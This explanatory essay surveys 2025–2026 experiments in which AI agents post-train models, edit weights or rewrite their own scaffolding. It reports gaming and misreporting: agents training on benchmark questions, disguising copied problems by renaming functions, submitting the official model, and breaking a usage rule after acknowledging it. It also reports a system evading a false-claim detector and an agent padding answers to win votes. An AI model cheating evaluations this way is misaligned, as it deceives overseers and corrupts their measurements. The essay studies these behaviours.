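The rules forbade training on test questions and submitting a different model. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the runs, and assigned the base model's score to any run it flagged. In the later part of the study, the auditor raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained model after its own attempts produced garbage.

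GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which allowed it to use a key for OpenAI's models only to run the evaluation. Two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that generating training data with the key was forbidden. At about hour seven, after several failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was by then no longer in the text available to the agent.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so ability can't be the whole explanation. The auditor may also have missed some cheating and flagged some innocent runs.

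### Borrowed human experience

Agents that waste six hours on a job that can't finish may lack practical experience more than intelligence. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents some of that experience as written instructions and ready-made scripts for each stage of the work. Before preparing data, an agent had to look at the exact format of the benchmark's questions. It had to try a small training run before a large one, always with the same training software. After each evaluation, it had to read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether the main fault lay in the data, the training or the prompt format. It also kept a log of every attempt.

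On PostTrainBench, these workflows raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 12.13 to 19.58. With the same open-source software, GPT-5.4's score rose from 19.71 to 23.35, so the gap between the two models halved. With OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.4 rose from 23.21 to 26.94. The weaker model gained more, as we would expect if the stronger one already knew some of what the instructions contained.

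The parts of the workflow seem to depend on one another. In tests with GPT-5.4 on one base model, the score was 32.6 with the full workflow and 26.7 with no guidance. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training instructions, the score fell to 20.2, worse than with no guidance. Scores on this benchmark vary from run to run, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures.

These gains support the view that models multiply expertise, because the agents got better at training models when they had instructions from people who had done it before. But those people wrote the instructions once and anyone can now reuse them, whereas Tao had to judge each of ChatGPT's replies during their conversation.

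### Ten agents and one base model

Training a model for a single test is much easier than making an assistant that people want to use. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the harder task. Each agent ran on a different frontier model, and all of them trained the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion weights, with about 3 billion active for any one token. Over six days, from 29 September to 5 October 2026, each agent could use 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and $300 worth of calls to the frontier model it ran on. The agents were told to train the strongest model possible and that people and hidden tests would judge the result, but the instructions named no benchmark.

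All ten agents produced a working assistant. Their first problem was that the base model had never learned the token that marks the end of a reply, so it never stopped writing. Grok 4.7 noticed this within five minutes. GLM-5.3 worked on memory errors for seven hours, running 39 test jobs, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times as fast as the standard one. The agents also shared 64 chips, and one of Kimi K3's jobs waited almost 31 hours to run. People ran the computers but chose none of the data and wrote none of the training code. They intervened once, when the agents' jobs had reserved so much memory that chips were idle.

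All the agents began with supervised finetuning on public data, and six then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

To compare the results, Huang and colleagues measured how far each agent had moved the base model towards NVIDIA Instruct, the version that Nvidia post-trained itself:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base model)

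In an invented example, the base model scores 20 on a benchmark, NVIDIA Instruct scores 70 and the agent's model scores 58. Progress is 100 × (58 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 76, so the agent has closed 76% of the gap. Huang and colleagues took the median progress across the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points. They required this lead because dividing by a small gap gives erratic results.

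The model that GPT-6 Astra trained closed a median of 76% of the gap. MiniMax M3.1 Flash came second with 57%, and the lowest figure was 32%. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, no agent's model beat NVIDIA Instruct. The biggest win was on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 21.7. But the Muse-trained model wrote out long chains of reasoning, while NVIDIA Instruct ran with its reasoning mode off. Huang and colleagues had switched it off because most of the agents' models answered without a reasoning mode. The 76% therefore measures progress towards NVIDIA Instruct with reasoning off, which may not be its best setting.

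Using more computing power did not lead to better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test that the agent had written itself. People still rated that model above two whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. More computing power presumably helps someone who knows what to try next, so the agents probably used much of theirs on failed jobs and on experiments that their own tests were too narrow to distinguish.

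Huang and colleagues found no cases of agents training on test sets. Astra twice found benchmark questions in the public data it was using, and each time it removed them and retrained from the base model without being told to. Newer models may explain the contrast with PostTrainBench, but the rules also differed, and an agent has less to gain from training on a test's questions if it doesn't know which test it will face.

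### What the agents did with human votes

For the human evaluation, visitors to a language-model conference and to a website asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models, and voted on which was better. Huang and colleagues turned the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. People tend to prefer long answers with many lists, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, so the main rating adjusts for length and formatting.

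With this adjustment, the Astra-trained model scored 1,095 and NVIDIA Instruct 1,094. Without it, NVIDIA Instruct led 1,182 to 1,161. Which comparison is fairer depends on why people liked the longer answers. If the extra length contained information they wanted, the adjustment removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding.

In the second stage, from 10 to 13 October, each agent received the questions, both answers and the votes from between 213 and 276 of its own model's contests. It had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. New voters compared the results, with the unchanged NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference. Eight of the ten models gained on it in the adjusted rating. The median gain was 28 points, which would raise a model's expected share of votes from 50% to 54%. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points, which raised its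 expected share against NVIDIA Instruct from 23% to 45%.

The gains with voters had no clear relation to the gains on benchmarks, as these five models show:

| Agent that trained the model | Change in adjusted human rating, relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 |
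| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 0 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between the two changes was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Part of MiniMax's loss came from formatting. On GPQA, 1,435 of its model's 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 80 before.

We can't credit the whole improvement to the votes, because the agents also had three more days of training and there was no comparison group without the feedback. All ten comparisons depend on NVIDIA Instruct's rating. If chance made that rating a little too high in the first stage, every model would seem to have improved relative to it in the second stage.

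Some agents clearly learned from the votes, though not always what users would have wanted. They found unfinished answers, repetition and needless refusals, and tried to fix them. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. The median answer from DeepSeek's model grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its earlier answers had often been too short to be useful, so much of this was probably a real improvement. Five of the ten models became wordier, but the median answer from Astra's model fell from 519 tokens to 305 and the model kept its place. Learning from the votes posed the same difficulty as training a model with a careless grader, except that here the graders were people.

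The instructions never mentioned safety, which improved in some cases and worsened in others. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer. After the first stage, three of the models scored worse than the base model. In the second, MiniMax's model worsened from 2.6 to 24.5, while DeepSeek's improved from 12.2 to 1.2. MiniMax's model also became more honest on another test, so we can't say that votes simply made models less safe. But a developer who watched only the human ratings would have seen MiniMax's model improve and missed that it had become more helpful with harmful requests.

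### A team of agents reaches the official version

Another experiment from October 2026 shows what agents can do with good tools and a score to aim at. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight graphics chips, spend 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the base models in PostTrainBench. The agents had to produce one model that did well on six kinds of task, without using a stronger model as a teacher. They could see their scores on one set of tests but didn't know there was a second set.

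On the hidden tests, the base model scored 9.2, the team's model 48.2, and Qwen's official instruction-tuned version 47.9. Under the shorter limits on answer length that applied during the campaign, the team's model scored 46.7 and the official version 48.0, so the team's model closed 97% of the gap between the base model and the official version. Neither difference between the team's model and the official version is statistically significant.

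The two models are level only on average. The team's model is better at code and multi-step tasks, but clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Without the multi-step tasks, it would trail by 4.2 points on the hidden tests in the campaign's own measurement. Qwen also has a version trained to reason at length, which scores 63.0, well above the team's model.

In one example from the log, an agent's first model scored 49.7, and many of its answers ran into the length limit. The agent read the cut-off answers and found that most of those to logic puzzles were stuck repeating themselves. These loops appeared when the model always took its most likely token, which is how the evaluation ran on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning hadn't removed them because it draws tokens at random, and answers produced that way rarely loop. The agent changed the training so that a quarter of the attempts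 always took the most likely token. Looping attempts then received no reward, and training made them less likely. The number of loops on a small test fell from 86 to 18, and the full score rose to 57.3, though the agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems. Within six hours, the other three agents had adopted the change.

The rest of the recipe combined known methods. The agents finetuned on public data, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of each other's models, and finetuned the result on its own best answers. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main data source, and none of them properly compared it with an alternative. Two later attempts to start from other data scored lower, and the agents dropped them. They often checked the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were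 correct.

This lack of variety may explain why progress slowed. Four people with different training would probably have disagreed more about where to begin than the agents did. The score on the visible tests reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost another $8,000. The whole campaign cost about $11,800, only 9% of it for the agents' own reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also report that earlier versions of Athanor, which prescribed how agents should plan experiments and get them approved, held back stronger agents more than they helped. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that written workflows helped, but Athanor still contained a good deal of human experience. It came with working programs for finetuning and reinforcement learning, a screened pool of datasets, and an evaluation that the agents couldn't alter. Running the starter programs unchanged closed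 30% of the gap on the hidden tests. Perhaps stronger agents need tools more than instructions, although nobody has compared the two directly.

The Athanor campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours, about 300 times as much as a single PostTrainBench run, and it happened only once. We therefore shouldn't credit the progress from PostTrainBench to Athanor to better agents alone.

### Training the trainers

The agents in these experiments relied on whatever skill at post-training they already had. Gao and colleagues tried to improve that skill with RSI-Dojo. They built 281 practice tasks, mostly from published research papers, in which an agent has to train a small model to do better on some dataset. Frontier models worked through the tasks with extra advice about common mistakes. Gao and colleagues kept a session only if the agent had worked sensibly and the model it trained had improved. They then finetuned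 other models on the 324 sessions they kept.

After this training, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights scored 29.95 on PostTrainBench, up from 13.08 and slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80 in the same tests. It completed a training run in all 28 combinations of base model and benchmark, up from 15. The Qwen model had the AutoTrainess workflows both before and after training, so the gain came on top of those instructions. The extra advice given to the frontier models was no longer provided, so some of it had in effect passed into the Qwen model's weights.

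The selection of sessions mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where 100 means matching the official models, the Qwen model scored 53.29, compared with 30.66 when Gao and colleagues selected sessions only for sensible working and 26.13 when they selected only for a better final model. The model made almost no progress on competition mathematics. The frontier models had rarely succeeded at the harder mathematics tasks, so few examples passed the selection. RLVR has a similar problem when every attempt at a question fails.

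RSI-Dojo comes closer to stage 5 than the other experiments because it made a model better at improving models. But stage 5 needs a chain of such improvements. Here people designed the process and ran the finetuning, and the examples came from other frontier models. The finished Qwen model then trained only models with 4 billion weights or fewer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had it repeat the process on a copy of itself. We also can't tell from one round of training whether a second would bring as large a gain, a smaller one or none.

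### What these experiments leave out

People supplied the base model in every case, and none of these agents attempted pretraining. If RLVR mostly makes existing ability more reliable, as Yue and colleagues argued, then the agents were largely drawing out abilities that developers had already trained into the base models. Much of the public data the agents used had also come from stronger models, so the ban on teachers in Athanor did not exclude help that those models had already given.

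The models were also small. Zhou and colleagues chose one with 4 billion weights because agents can train and test a model of that size many times in a few days, and the team fully evaluated 174 versions. Nobody can afford that many attempts with a frontier model, so an agent would have to be much better at predicting which experiments are worth running. That partly depends on research judgement, and Athanor's agents, which all chose the same data in the first hour, showed little sign of it.

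None of the agents came up with a fundamentally new method. This may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic argues that most progress comes from fixing what breaks, and curing the repetition loops was that kind of work. People also chose every goal. The agents worked effectively for days when the goal was a score, as in Athanor, but when it was to make a better assistant, some settled for making its answers longer.

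Every trained model was much weaker than the agent that trained it, which is the most important limit on these results. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a model with 4 billion weights that matches an official release from July 2025. GPT-6 Astra produced a model that roughly matches Nvidia's version of a 30-billion-weight model, but only after an adjustment for style. Neither result made Opus or Astra any better at training the next model. To build its own successor, an agent would have to improve on the strongest model available to it, with no better model to copy from and no finished version to show that the target was achievable.

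## Can a model improve its own weights, data or code?

None of the agents in those experiments learned anything lasting, so a second run would have started with the same skills and flaws. Some critics think this shows that today's language models are the wrong kind of learner, and that self-training cannot fix this.

### The wrong kind of learner

Dwarkesh Patel made this case in a June 2025 essay, arguing that employees are valuable less for raw intelligence than for what they learn over months, such as a client's preferences or a mistake they keep making. A model keeps whatever ability it had on release. Its user can write better instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. *Continually self-improving AI*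 (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists difficulty learning from small, specialised collections of text after pretraining as the first of three limits on current systems.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models have a more basic problem, which is that predicting text teaches them how people describe the world but not how the world responds when someone acts on it. He argues that they therefore can't foresee the results of their own actions well enough to plan. He would rather build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens next. If he is right, a language model that trained itself could get better at predicting text but would still have this limitation.

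Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data but fail unpredictably on cases far from it, so they also need explicit rules and symbols. If he is right, data that a model writes for itself would be of limited help, because the network that makes the errors would also write the data.

Improving a language model mostly involves code, text and measured results, so a model with a poor grasp of the physical world may still be able to do it. Marcus's objection is harder to defend if most of OpenAI's October proofs are correct. Patel's objection applies most directly to self-training, because researchers learn a great deal from their own failures.

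As a partial remedy, developers can let an agent keep notes, which leaves its weights unchanged. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic attributed Claude's painful progress through a Pokémon game mainly to its poor use of its memory system. One later method, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), divides the work between three roles. One carries out the task, another works out what went right or wrong, and the third adds the lesson to a handbook. Agents that rewrote the whole handbook each time gradually lost useful detail, so ACE only adds or edits single entries. It improved results by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones, according to a Chinese overview of the field by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (the pen name means "Capybara in Silicon Valley"). A method from November 2026, described in Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), also rewards the note-takers according to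 how well later attempts turn out. Notes let an agent draw on past experience, but they don't make the underlying model more able.

### Data that a model makes for itself

The oldest way to change the model itself is to have it write its own training data. In STaR (2022), a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and its developers finetuned it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. People still supplied the problems and the answers. Researchers at Meta then removed some of the human judgement with self-rewarding models, in which one model writes several answers, grades them, and learns from those grades.

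Absolute Zero removed the human problems too. One model both sets programming puzzles and solves them, and a program runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and each answer right. R-Zero splits a base model into a challenger, which sets questions, and a solver, which answers them, and trains the two in turn. The challenger earns most for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. If *p* is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer, the main part of the reward is

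1 − 2|*p* − ½|.

A question scores 0 if the solver always gives the same answer, 0.2 if 90% of its answers agree, and 1 if 50% agree.

Nobody knows the right answer to a question that the challenger has invented, so R-Zero counts the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger earns the most reward when the solver gives that answer half the time, but such an answer is more likely to be wrong than one the solver always gives. When it is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. R-Zero raised a Qwen model with 4 billion weights by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning, but 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that the quality of the answers and the model's performance both fell after a few rounds.

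Salvaggio's comparison with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker fits R-Zero quite well, since the solver's answers are checked only against its own vote. It fits Absolute Zero less well, because running a program can show that the model's answer is wrong. However, this limits Absolute Zero to puzzles that a program can check. People designed both training methods, so the models change what they study but not how they learn.

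### Model collapse

A model that learns from its own writing might also lose knowledge, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They finetuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process for several generations. The text got worse, and a later model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

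When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences for the next. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never sees the fact and can't pass it on. Common facts survive for a long time, so the early damage is easy to miss.

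The usual reply is that the experiment threw away the original text, which no sensible developer would do. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, if the first round leaves an error of *E*, replacing the data each time leaves an error of *nE* after *n* rounds. Keeping everything leaves

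*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

because each new round makes up a smaller share of the whole. After ten rounds the error is 10*E* with replacement but only 1.55*E* with accumulation, and the second figure never exceeds about 1.64*E*.

Filtering also helps. A test that rejects wrong answers adds information the model didn't have, so the next training set can be better than the model that generated it. But a filter for correctness doesn't protect variety, and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after RLVR looks much like a mild collapse. Collapse is therefore a serious danger for a system that discards its old data and checks nothing, though a system that keeps its old data and checks its outputs still has to manage it.

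### Training on its own notes

SEAL (short for "self-adapting language models"), published in June 2025 by researchers at MIT, gives the model some control over how it learns. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples in its own words and sometimes settings such as the size of each training step. The system finetunes the model on the self-edit and then tests it without the passage. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes an outer loop in which the model proposes several self-edits, and the system keeps those that led to better scores and finetunes the model on them so that it writes better self-edits in future.

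Before finetuning, a model with 7 billion weights answered about 33% of questions on the passages correctly. Finetuning it on the passages themselves barely helped, but after two rounds of the outer loop it answered 47.0%. Training on its own notes also worked better than training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This comes closer to self-improvement than R-Zero does because the model gets better at writing its own training data.

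Every trial of a self-edit requires a round of finetuning and a test, so the method takes a lot of compute. More seriously, new lessons overwrite old ones. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that performance on earlier tasks deteriorated when the researchers applied one self-edit after another. SEAL therefore falls short of stage 3 once it makes a series of changes.

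### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that changed its own weights without any training. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, which it could read and alter by writing Python code. It also received its marked answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could run itself up to 20 times, to compare edited and unedited versions or to look at its internal states, but the system blocked every normal training method. The system tested a proposed edit once on practice problems that the model had never seen, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

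In the best session, the model found that many of its answers hit the length limit before finishing. Some repeated a single sentence hundreds of times. Most of the model's layers carry forward a running summary of the text so far. The model added 0.5 to a setting in all 48 of these layers to make the summary fade faster. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

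The table compares the original model with the two best edits. The last column divides accuracy by the share of answers that finished.

| Version | Correct | Ran out of room | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

When the model finished, it was right about as often as before, so almost all the gain came from finishing more often. That is a useful fix, but these figures show little sign that the model became better at mathematics.

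Reports disagree on whether the gains accumulated. Huxiu describes eight successive rounds of improvement, while The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the newspaper's automated newsroom, says they did not accumulate. The Rio Times is right, because Fan and colleagues write in an appendix that every session began from the original weights. They leave further rounds on an edited model to future work.

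The abstract describes accuracy that "only rises" over eight sessions, which makes the confusion understandable. The model withdrew in five of those sessions. The other three produced edits that scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order, and each edit replaced the one before. But the sessions differed only in their random seed, so any order was equally likely, and three results fall in ascending order one time in six. If the sessions had run in reverse order, the same edits would have shown the model improving once and then getting worse.

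Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows of one of the copy's matrices (large tables of weights) with random noise. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. Capping only the matrix the model had identified would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model located the damage correctly but weakened the repair by changing the other 19.

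Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could then solve no problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That may well be true, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit in its first session. Fan and colleagues tested the larger model's edits to itself only on mathematics, so we don't know how they affected its other abilities. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November.

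### Why editing another model is different

Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had published a more striking result. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights that tended to repeat its reasoning until it reached its length limit. Astra could run the model at most 50 times and could not train it. It traced the fault to a pattern in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

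Astra edited other models and its own weights never changed, so this was not self-modification, and Astra's abilities stayed the same. The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, so Astra did not have to understand anything as complicated as itself. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that Astra had probably learned the technique from accounts of people doing it.

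The method also depends on the kind of fault, and repetition may be an unusually easy one to fix. Astra got no significant improvement when it tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely repeats itself, because ordinary mistakes in algebra have no single location in the weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks of this kind. The models could read small networks and write simple control programs directly as weights, but they could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

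*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a good edit by trying many rather than by understanding the network. This concern applies to Fan and colleagues' best edit, which added one number to the same setting throughout the model and could have been found by trying different values and checking the score. It applies less to another MIT result, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), in which Astra wrote, in one reply and without running any code, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout.

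Edits to a network can accumulate when another model makes them. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs that installed a new ability in a network and then added a second without losing the first. The language model's own weights stayed fixed, so the edits could not damage its judgement.

### Rewriting the code around the model

An agent is a model plus ordinary software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. That software is much easier to change than weights, and models write code well. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named after an older idea for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change beneficial. The newer system tests each change instead. It picks an agent from an archive, shows the agent its own code and a record of its failures, and lets it write a modified version. Any version that works joins the archive,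 even with a mediocre score, because its descendants may turn out to be the best.

The system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, from 20.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers kept the agent that wrote the modifications fixed, the score reached only 39.0%. This 11-point difference is some of the best evidence that a system can become better at improving itself. A simple explanation is that modifying the agent is itself a programming task. The system also learned some reward hacking. When asked to reduce false claims, it sometimes evaded the detector instead.

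Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved software used to build models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for further proposals. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training overall by about 1%. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, so this one must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. A model did help to build its successor more quickly, but further gains of this kind depend on finding more slow calculations to improve.

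Several groups built on this work in 2026. AIDE², from the company Weco, applies the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. In an eight-day run without human help, an outer agent proposed 100 rounds of changes to an inner one. The system rejected about 90% of them and kept seven successive improvements. It chose which to keep using a score hidden from the agent, which makes cheating harder. Weco reports that the final version matched or beat an agent its engineers had refined by hand for two years, including on tasks outside the run.

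Weco then used an improved version as the outer agent to test whether it was better at improving agents. It reached good results sooner, but its final score was no higher, so Weco did not claim that it was. This is a fairer test of recursion than a rising score, and few other groups report such a test.

Testing every candidate is also expensive. Huxiu cites an analysis in which checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. ELITE, from November 2026, avoids most of this cost by having the agent read several modified versions and combine their compatible ideas, without running each version on the benchmark. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% in about a ninth of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 86.7%. None of these systems changed the underlying model, so the model's abilities limit how much the agent can improve through better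 software.

### Does a model have to learn on the job?

Self-generated data (stage 1) works best where something outside the model checks it. The evidence for stage 3 is thinner. SEAL changed its weights repeatedly but lost earlier lessons. Qwen improved its weights once, and the change mostly helped it finish its answers. Neither experiment shows a model improving itself, keeping its other abilities, and then improving again from where it left off.

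But self-training can skip stage 3, because a model with fixed weights can put what it has worked out into another model's training data, as the frontier models in RSI-Dojo did. Learning then happens between releases rather than while a model is in use, and releases can be only two months apart, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were. So Patel did not contradict himself by arguing in 2025 that models don't learn on the job and in 2026 that they will soon automate AI research.

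Continual learning would still make the process work better. An agent with fixed weights that is six weeks into a failing line of research can draw only on what it or its colleagues wrote down, and people often can't say exactly why an approach has begun to look hopeless. If choosing experiments requires that kind of experience, models with fixed weights will continue to need someone who has it.

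## What human researchers still supply

When a laboratory builds a frontier model, people still choose which experiments to run. They also set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, as OpenAI acknowledges. Agents can already post-train a small model by themselves, so if "until models can train themselves" means more than that, models must take over these jobs too. Their ability to do so is hard to test, because whoever builds a benchmark has already decided the question and what counts as an answer.

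### Two papers that the agents got wrong

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question without seeing the paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then marked the result as they would a conference submission.

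One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs so much from earlier data that a model's predictions may be unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days (including a one-day extension), rented graphics chips, web access and $3,000 for model calls.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original researchers still firmly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

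The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones the researchers had started with, but the agents handled disappointing early results badly. In the personality project, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches in small experiments and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap".

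The agents sent drafts to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. Many of the subagent's objections matched those of the human experts. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones. Neither agent started again, although each had spent less than half of its budget for model calls. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The reviews therefore don't show that models can recognise good research before they can produce it.

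Two papers are a very small sample. The study's five runs were two pilots, the two main runs and one repeat with another model. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the agents had no option to report finding nothing worth publishing. The core team, which includes Narayanan, discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons not to generalise far, but they probably don't explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

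In the repeat, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the data question using OpenAI's Codex. It made nearly all the same mistakes, so the mistakes were not specific to Opus 4.8 or its software. But it found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Opus had mostly altered data artificially. Both models now have stronger successors, and even at the time Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. In November, some OpenAI researchers credited Codex with important ideas, but they were working with it, which is easier than having it work on a question alone for six days.

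### Ten problems with a score

Opus 4.8 did much better when it had something to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project at Anthropic, gave it ten common faults in language models' behaviour. One was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Another was giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

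1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method and writes it up before it has any results.
2. A second copy of the model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or learning from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five tests of the fault, and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.

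The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The program takes the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on three tests, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.43. A score of 0 on any test makes the overall score 0, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others.

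For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they reduced the faults and did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, the standard set-up achieved 23% of the possible improvement in one comparison and 29% in another.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, though, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

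Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't call this a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers had no chance to see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

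In 30 further runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and they did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Human judgement about where to begin therefore added little here. It probably added much more in deciding what to measure, because when the agents trained against only one test of a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

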